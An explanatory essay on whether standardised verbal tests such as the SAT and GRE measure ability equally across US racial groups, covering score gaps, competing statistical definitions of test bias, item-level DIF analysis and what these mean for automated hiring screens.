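# Do standardised tests measure verbal ability equally across racial groups, and what does this mean for automated hiring screens?

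## The tests, the score gaps and the meanings of bias

Standardised verbal tests cover reading, vocabulary and reasoning with words. Candidates answer comparable questions under similar conditions and are scored by the same rules. Universities use the tests in admissions, psychologists use them to assess individuals, and employers use them to choose whom to interview. In the United States, average scores differ between racial groups, and for about sixty years researchers have asked whether the same score means the same thing regardless of a candidate's race. The answer matters for hiring because many employers now use automated screens, software that scores, ranks or rejects applicants before a person considers them.

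Verbal ability here means a person's developed skill with words, reading and verbal reasoning at the time of the test. Two groups' average scores may differ because the groups differ in this ability, because the test is harder for one group for reasons unrelated to it, or both. The gap alone therefore does not show whether the test measures verbal ability equally across the groups, or why the groups differ in ability if they do.

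### What the tests ask

About two million American school-leavers take the SAT, an admissions test, each year. Most questions in its Reading and Writing section are based on a short passage. A common type asks the candidate to fill in a blank, as in this invented example: "The archive holds eleven letters from the mill's owner, and nine concern a single lawsuit. A historian who relied on them alone would probably form a ______ picture of the owner's life." The choices are "complete", "distorted", "cheerful" and "modern". The question requires no rare vocabulary, but the candidate has to follow the inference.

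The GRE is used similarly in graduate admissions, and its Verbal Reasoning section depends more on word knowledge. One question type gives six words for a single blank and asks for the two that produce sentences alike in meaning. For "Although the reviewer's tone was ______, the verdict was harsh", with the options genial, terse, affable, caustic, erudite and weary, the answer is "genial" and "affable". Candidates get credit only if they choose both, so knowing just one of the words may not be enough.

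In individual intelligence tests, such as the Wechsler scales, a psychologist asks one person questions aloud. In a typical verbal subtest, the examiner might ask how a river and a road are alike. "Both are routes for travel" would earn more points than "both are long", because it is more abstract. The examiner therefore has to judge each spoken reply against a scoring guide.

Employers mostly buy much shorter tests. In a standard format, the applicant reads a few sentences and then marks a statement true, false or "cannot say". For example, the text might read: "All warehouse staff complete safety training before their first shift. Some office staff also complete it." The correct answer to "Most people who complete the training work in the warehouse" is "cannot say", because the text gives no numbers. The time limit is usually tight. Some products mix verbal items with arithmetic and logic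 and report one total, so the employer receives a general score that only partly reflects verbal ability. One example is the Wonderlic, a long-established hiring test whose classic form has fifty questions and a twelve-minute limit.

All four families of tests draw on verbal ability, but they also draw on other things that differ between families, such as speed, rare vocabulary and ease in talking to a stranger. Evidence that one family works equally well across groups is some reason to expect the same of another, but does not guarantee it.

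### Four statistics, with one small example

Suppose four people in group A score 43, 49, 51 and 57, for an average of 50. The standard deviation describes how far scores typically lie from the average. Squaring each person's distance from the average gives 49, 1, 1 and 49. The mean of these squares is 25, and its square root, 5, is the standard deviation. Four people in group B score 39, 45, 47 and 53, so their average is 46 and their standard deviation is also 5.

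The standardised difference (d) is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Here it is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare gaps on tests with different scales. A d of 0.8 doesn't determine which of two individuals scored higher. In this example, the best scorer in group B beats three of the four people in group A.

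Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers go together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Suppose the four people in group A later receive job ratings of 49, 43, 57 and 51, in the same order as before. Each person's distance from the average test score is multiplied by their distance from the average rating. The correlation is the mean of these products (7) divided by the product of the two standard deviations (5 × 5), which is 0.28. Higher scorers tend to receive higher ratings, with plenty of exceptions.

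Reliability is the consistency of a test's scores, and one way to estimate it is to correlate the scores from two sittings. If group A takes a second version of the test and the two middle people swap scores, giving 43, 51, 49 and 57, the correlation is 0.96. High reliability means that little of the variation in scores comes from luck on the day, but a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, or measure the right thing unequally.

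Length is the main source of reliability, and this matters for the short tests that employers buy. The GRE itself supplies an illustration. In September 2023 its owner, the non-profit testing organisation ETS, cut the verbal part from two sections of 20 questions to one of 12 and one of 15, as ETS's *A Snapshot of the Individuals Who Took the GRE General Test* records, while keeping the score scale. A standard formula, due to Spearman and Brown, predicts the effect of such a cut: if r is the old reliability and k the new length as a fraction of the old, the new reliability is kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). With k at 27/40, a test that began at 0.90 would fall to about 0.86, provided the remaining questions were no better than the discarded ones. (Test-makers try to keep better ones, so the real loss may be smaller.)

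Luck on the day also shrinks d. It widens the spread of scores within each group without changing the averages, so the gap is smaller relative to the spread. The observed d equals the d on a perfectly reliable test multiplied by the square root of the actual test's reliability. For example, a gap of 0.80 on a perfectly reliable test becomes 0.72 on a test with a reliability of 0.81. A short, noisy test can therefore show a smaller gap than a long one without being any fairer.

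### How large the gaps are

The *2025 SAT Suite of Assessments Annual Report* (2025) from the College Board, which owns the SAT, gives average scores by group for all test-takers in the school class of 2025. Reading and Writing scores range from 200 to 800. Across all test-takers, the average was 521 and the standard deviation was 121.

That last figure is slightly too large for computing d, because it includes the differences between groups as well as the spread within them. Removing those differences, which account for about 14% of the total variance, leaves a typical within-group standard deviation of about 112. The last column of the table uses this smaller figure.

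| Group | Test-takers | Average, Reading and Writing | d relative to White average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 217,459 | 599 | +0.44 |
| White | 743,981 | 550 | – |
| Two or more races | 82,032 | 550 | 0.00 |
| Hispanic/Latino | 537,624 | 474 | −0.68 |
| Native Hawaiian/Other Pacific Islander | 3,053 | 470 | −0.71 |
| Black/African American | 250,887 | 464 | −0.77 |
| American Indian/Alaska Native | 9,237 | 445 | −0.94 |

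If scores in each group follow a bell curve, a d of 0.77 means that about 22% of Black test-takers score above the White average. The 14% figure means that the rest of the variation in SAT verbal scores, about 86%, is between people in the same racial category.

The following year's class averaged 528, seven points higher, according to the College Board's *As the SAT Turns 100, Nearly 2 Million Students* (2026). The announcement reports gains in every demographic group but doesn't give the group averages, so the gaps could have widened, narrowed or stayed the same.

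These numbers cover only people who took the SAT, and who takes it depends on where they live and what they plan to do. Some states give the test to every eleventh-grader during the school day; elsewhere, mostly students considering college sign up for a weekend test. In the class of 2025, students who tested only on a school day averaged 464 in Reading and Writing, and those who tested only at weekends averaged 585. This 121-point difference is larger than the gap between Black and White test-takers. If the mix of school-day and weekend candidates within any group changed, that group's average would change even if nobody's skill did. For this reason, the College Board advises caution in comparing schools, districts or states.

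The racial categories are also rough. Test-takers choose their own, and 8% of the class of 2025 gave no answer. "Asian" groups the children of Korean engineers with the children of Hmong refugees, and "Hispanic/Latino" covers both recent immigrants and families who have spoken English for generations. The GRE figures have similar limits. ETS takes race from a background questionnaire that candidates may leave partly blank, and it notes that fewer people answer the question on race than the one on gender. It breaks scores down by race only for US citizens. Most research on test bias compares Black and White Americans, partly because checking individual questions for bias requires many people from each group at each level of ability, and a national class with 3,053 Pacific Islanders has too few. Findings about Black and White test-takers may not apply to other groups, particularly those in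 which many members grew up speaking another language.

The usual reference for employment is *Ethnic Group Differences in Cognitive Ability in Employment and Educational Settings* (2001), by Philip Roth, Craig Bevier, Philip Bobko and colleagues. This meta-analysis pooled the results of earlier studies covering more than six million people, most of them applicants to universities or the armed forces. The Black–White difference was about one standard deviation on college admission tests and on general ability tests taken by applicants to private employers. The Hispanic–White difference was somewhat smaller.

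A gap of one standard deviation is a poor guide to the gap on any particular hiring test, for three reasons. The first is that it describes general scores, and a total tends to show a larger gap than its parts. In 2025, the Black–White gap on the SAT was 0.71 standard deviations for Reading and Writing, 0.69 for mathematics and 0.74 for the two combined, using the standard deviations for all test-takers. The combined gap in points is the sum of the section gaps (86 + 87 = 173), but the standard deviation of the total score is 235, less than the sum of the sections' standard deviations (121 + 126 = 247), because some people who do well in one section do less well in the other. The effect is larger when a test has more sections and the correlations between them are weaker. An employer who replaces a general test with a purely verbal one may see a smaller gap for this reason alone.

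Another reason is the difference between applicants and people already in the job. Roth and colleagues found smaller gaps among job-holders, as one would expect if employers had hired partly on test scores or on things correlated with them. The SAT figures show how strong this effect can be. Excluding everyone who scored below 600 shrinks the Black–White gap from 86 points to roughly 10, if each remaining test-taker is placed at the middle of their published score band. A vendor who reports a small gap among a client's current staff has therefore shown little about the gap to expect among applicants.

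The gap also varies with job complexity. When Roth and colleagues compared applicants for the same kind of job, the gap was close to 0.9 for low-complexity jobs and close to 0.7 for medium-complexity jobs. The likely explanation is again selection, this time by applicants and their schools. Demanding jobs require qualifications, and people with the same qualifications differ less in their test scores than the general public does. The best forecast for a screen would come from people applying for the same job and taking the same test.

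### What "bias" can mean

People who argue over whether these tests are biased are often asking different questions, and answering one may not answer the others.

In everyday argument, people often treat the score gap itself as bias. The argument for this usage assumes that the groups do not differ in the quality the test claims to measure, so a test that gives them different average scores must be faulty. Many people would accept that assumption for some supposed qualities, such as inborn potential. It is much harder to defend for developed verbal ability, because children who receive worse schooling or fewer books can be expected to end up with less of the skill. Similarly, a blood test that finds more anaemia in a poor district than in a rich one may be accurate. Specialists in testing therefore treat a gap as a reason to investigate. They would also investigate a test with no gap, because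 it could be missing a real difference.

A narrower meaning of bias concerns single questions. A reading question that depends on sailing vocabulary may be harder for candidates who have never been near a boat, even when they read as well as those who have. Psychometricians, who study tests statistically, say a question has differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder for one group than for another among people matched on ability. A question that fewer Black than White candidates answer correctly has no DIF if the difference disappears among candidates of equal ability.

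Bias can also affect the test as a whole. The subtests might correlate differently in different groups, so that the total score reflects a different mix of skills in each. The strictest standard here is measurement invariance, which requires that people with the same underlying ability have the same distribution of scores regardless of group.

Employers and admissions officers usually care more about prediction. For them, a test is biased if people from different groups who get the same score later perform differently on average, for example if Black and White applicants who both score 60 differ in average job performance. Checking for this bias requires a measure of performance, called the criterion, and flaws in that measure can distort the result. If supervisors rate one group unfairly, a biased test can look unbiased, or vice versa. This definition also raises the question of whether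 the groups differ as much in job performance as they do in test scores.

Bias can also refer to a consequence, when the use of a test turns away more people from one group. Many psychometricians would rather not call this bias, since it depends on how an employer uses the scores as well as on the questions. The same test may exclude many people at one firm and hardly anyone at another. Their objection to the word is sound, but a rejected applicant still has good reason to care about the consequence. A test can measure reading skill accurately in every group and still do needless harm if the job involves almost no reading.

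The sociologist Christopher Jencks described a further problem, which he called labelling bias, in *Racial Bias in Testing* (1998), a chapter in a book on the Black–White score gap. Labelling bias arises when a test measures one thing well but is named for something else. For example, two applicants may have an equal capacity to learn, though one went to a well-funded school and the other to a school that went through four English teachers in a year. A verbal test may correctly show that the first applicant now reads better. But if the test report calls the result "verbal aptitude", and the employer takes that to mean potential, the employer will wrongly conclude that the second applicant has less potential. Jencks thought the danger was greatest with the words "intelligence" and "aptitude", which many people take to mean something inborn.

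The SAT began in 1926 as the Scholastic Aptitude Test, and the College Board dropped "aptitude" from the name only in the 1990s. Vendors still sell short hiring tests as aptitude tests. The label has some basis, because present skill helps to predict how quickly somebody will learn related things. How much harm it does depends on the job. An employer who needs a proofreader immediately wants to know about developed skill, whatever its origin, but one who plans to train recruits for a year is much more likely to be misled. Analysing the questions or the scores cannot detect labelling bias, because the fault lies in how people interpret the scores.

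### How a screen turns a score into a decision

The simplest screening method is a cut-off, where only applicants who score at or above a fixed mark go forward. Adverse impact occurs when a selection step passes one group at a markedly lower rate than another. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, flags a step when one group's pass rate is under 80% of the highest group's rate.

The employer's choice of cut-off greatly affects the result. The table below treats the SAT class of 2025 as job applicants and applies four pass marks to the College Board's published Reading and Writing scores. One of these marks, 480, is the College Board's benchmark, the score at which a student has a 75% chance of earning at least a C in first-semester college courses such as history or writing.

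| Pass mark | Asian | White | Hispanic/Latino | Black | Black rate as a share of the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 94% | 91% | 76% | 73% | 78% |
| 480 | 85% | 76% | 48% | 44% | 52% |
| 600 | 55% | 35% | 15% | 12% | 22% |
| 700 | 23% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 9% |

The test, the people and the value of d are the same in every row. At a cutoff of 400, the Black pass rate is just under four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and at 700 it is less than a tenth of it. The four-fifths rule compares every group with the highest, so at 600 it would also flag the White pass rate, which is 64% of the Asian rate. Two employers who use the same test with different cutoffs can therefore have very different records of adverse impact, and neither record shows whether the questions are biased.

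The second method is ranking, in which the software sorts applicants by score and passes the top fifty, say, to a recruiter. There is still a pass mark, but it depends on the number of applicants. If twice as many people apply for the same number of interviews, the mark rises without the employer having decided to raise it. A higher mark can change the racial mix of those who pass. In the class of 2025, Black students made up 13% of SAT takers but only about 3% of those who scored 700 or more in Reading and Writing.

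In the third method, the score is one input to a model that combines it with other information, such as work history or questionnaire answers, into a single rating. A strong record elsewhere can make up for a weak verbal score. How much of the gap in verbal scores carries over to the ratings depends on the test's weight in the model and on whether the other inputs also show gaps. The employer may not have chosen that weight, because developers often let the software derive it from data on past applicants or employees.

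## Why equal measurement and equal prediction are different standards

Two of the standards described above are equal scores for equal ability (equal measurement) and equal later performance for equal scores (equal prediction). If the groups differ in average ability and the test is not perfectly reliable, a test that meets one standard will usually fail the other. Even so, psychologists have often offered evidence of equal prediction as proof of equal measurement.

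### The two definitions

Let θ (theta) stand for a person's verbal ability, X for their test score and g for their group. Measurement invariance holds when, for every level of ability and every group,

f(X | θ, g) = f(X | θ)

Here f is the distribution of scores, and the vertical bar means "among people with". The formula means that once we know someone's ability, knowing their group gives us no further information about their likely score. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, credit this general form to the psychometrician Mellenbergh and stress that it does not require groups to have equal average scores.

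The equation covers the whole distribution of scores as well as the average. Suppose equally able candidates from two groups both average 60, but scores vary more in one group. A pass mark of 70 would then let through more people from that group, and the test would not be invariant.

Researchers usually work with a straight-line version, X = τ + λθ + ε. The measurement intercept τ is the expected score when θ is zero, the loading λ is the number of points the score rises for each unit of ability, and ε is an error that averages zero. Invariance requires τ, λ and the variance of ε to be the same in every group. If one group's τ is three points lower and its λ is the same, its members score three points lower, on average, than equally able people in other groups.

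Whether a difference in τ counts as bias depends on what the test is for. Suppose members of one group know fewer words than their general verbal ability would suggest. On Wicherts and Dolan's account, a vocabulary subtest would then be biased as a measure of general verbal ability, but not as a measure of vocabulary.

Anne Cleary of ETS published the prediction standard in 1968. It relies on a regression line, which gives the average value of the criterion at each test score. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, a history by Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), Cleary called a test biased if predictions from one common line were "consistently too high or too low for members of the subgroup". She thought "unfair" fitted best when the predictions were too low. Under her rule, a test is fair if the same line fits every group, which can be written as E(Y | X, g) = E(Y | X), where E is the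 average, Y the criterion, X the test score and g the group.

Cleary's rule is easy to apply because it does not refer to ability. An employer needs only the test scores, the later performance ratings and each person's group. Measurement invariance is harder to check because it depends on ability, θ, which nobody can observe directly.

The US testing profession has endorsed both ideas. The 1999 edition of its joint rulebook, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, describes fairness as equal average scores for people of equal standing on whatever the test measures. Five pages later, it gives Cleary's rule as a broadly accepted definition of the absence of bias.

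### A worked example

Suppose ability (θ) averages 0 in group A and −1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The test score is X = θ + error, where the error averages 0 and has a variance of 0.25 in both groups. The criterion is Y = θ + random noise. This test is measurement invariant because the same formula relates ability to scores in both groups.

The slope of a regression line is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Within each group, X and Y share only θ, so their covariance is the variance of θ, which is 1. The variance of X is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the slope is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. (This is also the test's reliability within each group.)

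A regression line always passes through the point where both variables are average. In group A that point is (0, 0), which gives Y = 0.8X. In group B it is (−1, −1), which gives Y = 0.8X − 0.2, a parallel line 0.2 lower. An employer who used A's line for everyone would therefore overpredict the performance of B applicants by an average of 0.2 at every score. If the employer instead fitted one line to equal numbers from both groups, the predictions would average about 0.08 too high for B and 0.08 too low for A.

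So a perfectly invariant test fails Cleary's rule, because a high score reflects some mixture of ability and luck, and the likely mixture depends on how common high ability is in the group. Among people who score 1, average ability is 0.8 in group A but 0.6 in group B. In the formula Truman Kelley gave in 1927, average ability at a given score is the score times the reliability, plus the group's average times one minus the reliability. For group B this gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

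Now suppose the test understates the ability of everyone in B by 0.25, perhaps because some passages assume knowledge that is less common in that group. B's average score falls to −1.25, while its average performance stays at −1. The slope is still 0.8, and 0.8 × (−1.25) = −1, so B's line is now Y = 0.8X, the same as A's. The test passes Cleary's rule, even though members of B score 0.25 lower, on average, than equally able members of A.

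Roger Millsap proved the general result in 1997. As summarised in *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (Borsboom, 2006), if two groups differ in average ability and the same regression line fits both, the test must be biased as a measure. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) draws an odd consequence from Millsap's later work: a developer whose invariant test failed Cleary's rule could make it pass by adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group.

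The proof assumes that a single ability underlies both the test and the criterion. If that assumption is wrong, the conflict can disappear. If members of B were more diligent and so performed 0.2 better than their verbal ability implied, the same regression line would fit both groups on the invariant test in the example. The conflict also disappears when the groups have the same average ability or the test is perfectly reliable.

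A test can also fail both standards. The table varies how much the test understates group B's ability and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Understatement of B | B's line compared with A's | What a prediction study would report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 lower | Overprediction of B |
| 0.10 | 0.12 lower | Overprediction of B |
| 0.25 | The same | No difference |
| 0.50 | 0.20 higher | Underprediction of B |

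The second row matters most for interpreting the research because the test there is biased against B, yet a prediction study would find that it overpredicts B's performance, and a reader might conclude that it favours B. Wicherts and Millsap (2009) make this point in a short article, *The absence of underprediction does not imply the absence of measurement bias*. Researchers have often found that tests overpredict the performance of Black Americans, but that finding by itself is compatible with a test that is invariant, mildly biased against them or biased in their favour.

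Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In a printed reply to Borsboom, the psychologist Lee Anna Clark suggested that Millsap's point may be strictly true but makes no difference in applied settings. The example allows a rough check. For an invariant test, the distance between the lines is the gap in ability multiplied by one minus the reliability. If the gap is one standard deviation, the distance is 0.05 standard deviations for a test with a reliability of 0.95 and 0.30 for one with a reliability of 0.70. Clark's view therefore looks reasonable for a long test taken by a broad population, but much less reasonable for a short hiring test.

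Reliability also depends on who takes the test. Borsboom and colleagues note that SAT scores are highly reliable among all test-takers but may be considerably less reliable among the applicants to one college, because those applicants have already largely sorted themselves by score. In the example, halving the variance of ability within each group would cut the reliability from 0.80 to 0.67. However, the ability gap between the groups may also be smaller among applicants who are otherwise alike.

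### Error rates at a pass mark

Measurement invariance doesn't guarantee equal error rates either. Borsboom and colleagues define selection invariance as equality between groups in four rates: the share of suitable people who pass, the share of unsuitable people who fail, the share of passers who are suitable and the share of failures who are unsuitable. They proved that a measurement-invariant test cannot meet this definition when the groups differ in average ability.

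Suppose a person in the example is suitable for the job if θ is at least 0, and the pass mark is also 0. If ability and error follow bell curves, the results are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B, invariant test | Group B, test understating B by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who are suitable | 50% | 16% | 16% |
| People who pass | 50% | 19% | 13% |
| Suitable people who pass | 85% | 78% | 64% |
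| Unsuitable people who fail | 85% | 93% | 96% |
| Passers who are suitable | 85% | 67% | 78% |
| Failures who are unsuitable | 85% | 96% | 93% |

With the invariant test, suitable members of group B fail more often than suitable members of group A (22% against 15%), but members of B who pass are also more likely to be unsuitable than members of A who pass. Someone concerned about wrongly rejected applicants would therefore consider the test hard on group B, while an employer worried about bad hires would consider it lenient.

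Both differences arise because mistakes are most common close to the pass mark. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate this with two groups in which everyone is suitable. People with an ability of 1 have a 16% chance of failing through bad luck, and people with an ability of 2 have a 2% chance. In the lower group, 80% of people are at 1 and 20% are at 2, so the overall failure rate is 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 13%. In the higher group the proportions are reversed, and the failure rate is about 5%. Equally able people have the same chance of failing in either group, so the overall rates differ only because more of the lower group are close to the pass mark.

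The last column of the table shows the results in this example when the test is biased so that it satisfies Cleary's rule. Of the suitable people in B, 36% now fail, up from 22%. The share of B's passers who are suitable gets closer to A's but still doesn't equal it.

Borsboom and colleagues simulated an invariant test to see how large these differences would be in realistic conditions. The two groups taking it were equally large, and their average abilities were one standard deviation apart. The employer accepted either the top 5% or the top 25% of all candidates. The share of suitable people who passed was consistently 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the lower-scoring group. The share of passers who were suitable was also lower in that group, by up to 20 points when the test was less reliable. A more reliable test narrowed this second difference, but only an almost perfectly reliable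 one had much effect on the first.

An employer could equalise some of the rates by setting a different pass mark for each group, but would then treat equally able people differently. Borsboom and colleagues prefer to give extra questions to everyone who scores near the pass mark, because most errors occur there. This would reduce the differences without removing them.

In *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, Heesen and Romeijn (2022) later corrected the part of the proof that dealt with groups whose abilities are spread unequally. The result for equal spreads stands, and they extended it beyond bell curves to a wider family of distributions, and to any test on which the chance of passing depends only on ability and rises with it.

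### The definitions of the 1970s and the later proofs

Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that psychometricians had been arguing about rates like these since the early 1970s. In 1971, Robert Thorndike proposed that the number of people selected from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group. That same year, Robert Linn described, but did not advocate, a third condition, under which the people selected are equally likely to succeed whatever their group.

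These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same test. In the example, suitable people are those who would succeed. The invariant test passes one person for every suitable person in group A, but 1.17 in group B, so it favours B by Thorndike's standard. By Cole's standard it disadvantages B, because 78% of suitable people in B pass, compared with 85% in A. By Linn's standard it favours B, because only 67% of those who pass in B are suitable.

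Richard Darlington showed in 1971 why such disagreements were unavoidable. He restated the competing ideas as rules about the correlation between group membership and test score. Suppose the criterion correlates 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with the test.

- Cleary's rule requires a correlation between group and score of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4.
- Thorndike's rule requires 0.2, the same as the correlation between group and criterion.
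- A third rule, under which group has no link with score among people with equal criterion performance, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
- A fourth, under which the groups have equal average scores, requires 0.

The first three agree only if the test predicts the criterion perfectly or the groups do not differ on the criterion. Darlington's version also shows that under Cleary's rule, the worse a test predicts, the larger the score gap must be for the test to count as fair. If the test's correlation with the criterion fell below 0.2, the required correlation between group membership and test score would exceed 1, so no test could meet the rule.

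The third rule resembles measurement invariance, except that it uses the criterion as a proxy for ability. Hutchinson and Mitchell cite John Hunter and Frank Schmidt's objection that college grades are a proxy for ability, and that grades earned years after an entrance exam cannot have caused the exam score.

Research of this kind largely stopped after 1976. By then several participants had concluded that each definition depended on a judgement about whose mistakes matter most, and that statistics could not settle that judgement. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick wanted selectors to state the value they placed on each outcome, including the social value of reducing disadvantage, and to choose accordingly.

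The same argument arose again in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high risk. The tool's developer replied that defendants rated high risk were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they occurred together because the reoffending rates in the data differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

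Her proof uses an identity that holds for any pass–fail decision. In hiring terms, let p be the share of a group that is suitable, V the share of passers who are suitable and S the share of suitable people who pass. Then

share of unsuitable people who pass = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − V) ÷ V × S

Suppose that in each of two groups, 80% of the applicants who pass a screen are suitable, and 80% of suitable applicants pass. If half of the first group is suitable, 20% of its unsuitable applicants pass. If a fifth of the second group is suitable, only 5% of its unsuitable applicants pass. Because the groups differ in the share who are suitable, equalising the pass rate for unsuitable applicants would mean letting at least one of the two 80% rates differ between the groups.

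Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores that are probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They set three conditions. In each group, about 70% of people given a score of 70%, for example, should turn out to be suitable. Suitable people should receive the same average score in each group, and so should unsuitable people. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups contain equal shares of suitable people. They can hold approximately only if one of those situations is approximately true. The proof applies to every method of assigning scores, including human judgement, so better software cannot avoid this constraint.

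The first of these conditions is close to Cleary's rule, and Chouldechova notes that testing specialists call a score that meets this condition free from predictive bias. Heesen and Romeijn compare the 2008 result with the newer proofs, which show that at least one kind of error rate must differ between groups. For the 2008 result, Borsboom and colleagues also assumed that the test works identically across groups at every level of ability, so they could show that all four rates differ and in which direction.

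### The case for prediction, and its dependence on the criterion

Borsboom and colleagues think that psychologists should define test bias by measurement invariance. Many people who select applicants for a living would disagree, with good reason. An employer uses a test to find out how well each applicant will do the job, and the score is misleading if the same score forecasts different performance for different groups. Kleinberg and colleagues add that such a score gives the decision-maker a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to group. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, describe overprediction as an unearned benefit and underprediction as a penalty. The measurement specialist Michael Kane, also replying to Borsboom, said that failures of equal prediction in hiring and admissions cause social, political and ethical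 problems, whatever they imply about measurement.

This argument shows that prediction matters, but it is less convincing as a reason to ignore measurement, because following it fully would lead to a practice few employers would defend. If an invariant test overpredicts group B's performance by 0.2, an employer would get the most accurate forecast by deducting 0.2 from every B applicant's predicted performance. Two people with identical answers would then receive different ratings because of their race. The statistician Howard Wainer, whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, would allow group averages to be used in a medical diagnosis, where accuracy is the only aim, but not in a selection test, which is a contest between people.

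The case for prediction also assumes that the criterion is sound. Thorndike objected that the earlier discussion had treated it as "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". Unreliability is a less serious problem for Cleary's rule than irrelevance or bias, because random noise in performance ratings makes the regression lines harder to estimate but does not move them up or down.

A prediction study needs an unbiased criterion. In the bottom row of the table of understatements, the test understates group B by 0.5 and B's line is 0.2 higher than A's, so a study with fair ratings would show underprediction. If supervisors rated everyone in B 0.2 lower than their work deserves, B's line would drop by 0.2 and coincide with A's. The study would show no difference between the lines, and the test would satisfy Cleary's rule even though both the test and the ratings were biased against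 B. If the test were invariant, the same unfair ratings would double the apparent overprediction of B, from 0.2 to 0.4.

Borsboom and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide which outcome is relevant and when to measure it, and that a different decision can change the result. A call centre might judge its recruits by calls handled in the first month or by customer complaints over two years. A verbal test could overpredict a group's performance on one measure and underpredict it on the other, even though the test measured verbal ability in the same way in both cases.

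An employer also cannot detect these problems by analysing the same scores and ratings more carefully. In *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, Millsap and Meredith (1992) concluded that studies using only observed measures cannot, in general, establish whether measurement bias is present. An employer who relies on Cleary's rule therefore needs separate evidence that the performance ratings are fair, such as work samples graded by people who do not know whose work they are reading.

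## Item studies: do matched test-takers answer each question alike?

To check a question for differential item functioning (DIF), researchers need candidates matched on verbal ability. They usually match them by total score on the same test, as a substitute for ability, and then compare how often Black and White candidates with equal totals answer the question correctly.

### Comparing one question at a time

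Suppose 600 White and 500 Black candidates take a test. An analyst sorts them into three bands by total score and counts how many in each band get one question right. (Real studies use many more bands, often one for each possible score.)

| Total score | White, right | White, wrong | Black, right | Black, wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 60 | 140 | 300 |
| Middle | 120 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
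| High | 240 | 60 | 75 | 25 | 400 |

Overall, 67% of the White candidates and 47% of the Black candidates answer correctly. Part of this gap exists because more of the Black candidates are in the low band, and the standardisation index removes that part. In the three bands, 40%, 60% and 80% of White candidates answer correctly. If Black candidates had the same success rates within each band, 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 280 of them would answer correctly, or 56%. The index is the actual rate minus this predicted rate, 0.47 − 0.56 = −0.09. The minus sign means the question is harder for Black candidates than for White candidates with similar totals.

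The Mantel-Haenszel method, which comes from medical statistics, uses odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. In the middle band the odds are 120 ÷ 80 = 1.5 for White candidates and 100 ÷ 100 = 1 for Black candidates, so the odds ratio is 1.5. The method combines the bands into a single ratio:

α = Σ(White right × Black wrong ÷ all) ÷ Σ(White wrong × Black right ÷ all)

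Here the ratio is (18.67 + 30 + 15) ÷ (12 + 20 + 11.25), or 1.47. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. To convert the ratio to its scale of question difficulty, ETS multiplies the natural logarithm of the ratio by −2.35, which gives −0.91.

ETS sorts questions into three categories by the size of this last number, as *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) explains. Category A contains questions whose value is below 1.0 in absolute terms or not statistically distinguishable from zero. Category C contains those whose absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0. Category B contains the rest. If half of the White candidates at some score level answer a question correctly, a value of −1.0 means that about 40% of the matched Black candidates do, and −1.5 means about 35%. The question in the example is therefore in category A, "little or no difference", although the share who answer it correctly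 is nine percentage points lower among matched Black candidates.

A large DIF value doesn't prove that a question is unfair. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer, which might be easier for women than for men with the same total score. The question would be fair on a licensing test for nurses, because every nurse should know the answer, but it might not be fair on a test of general knowledge. A question can also show DIF because it measures a legitimate skill that the rest of the test barely covers, such as geometry in a test that is mostly algebra.

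### What researchers found in SAT questions

*Differential Item Functioning for Minority Examinees on the SAT* (Schmitt and Dorans, 1988) brought together studies of Asian, Hispanic and Black candidates. Among candidates whose best language was English, very few questions showed large DIF for any group. Questions on a subject of special interest to one group tended to favour that group. Homographs, words with the same spelling but different meanings, tended to disadvantage all three groups. Schmitt and Dorans called these findings tentative and noted that the findings did not explain all of the DIF.

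They also found that Black and Hispanic candidates worked through the test more slowly than matched White candidates. Questions near the end of a timed section can look harder for these groups, regardless of content, because fewer of their members reach them. This matters for the short hiring tests described earlier, because their time limits are tight and rewriting a question would not help someone who never reaches it.

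Researchers paid particular attention to analogies, which the SAT dropped in 2005. *How and Why Standardized Tests Systematically Underestimate African-Americans' True Verbal Ability* (Freedle, 2006) reprints several from the 1980s. In an easy one, candidates had to find the pair of words related in the same way as "bark" and "tree", and the answer was "skin" and "fruit". Black candidates did worse on easy analogies like this than White candidates with the same total score, but better on some hard ones, such as matching "surreptitious" and "stealth" with "clandestine" and "secrecy". "Bark" is also the noise a dog makes, so the easy example fits what Schmitt and Dorans found about homographs.

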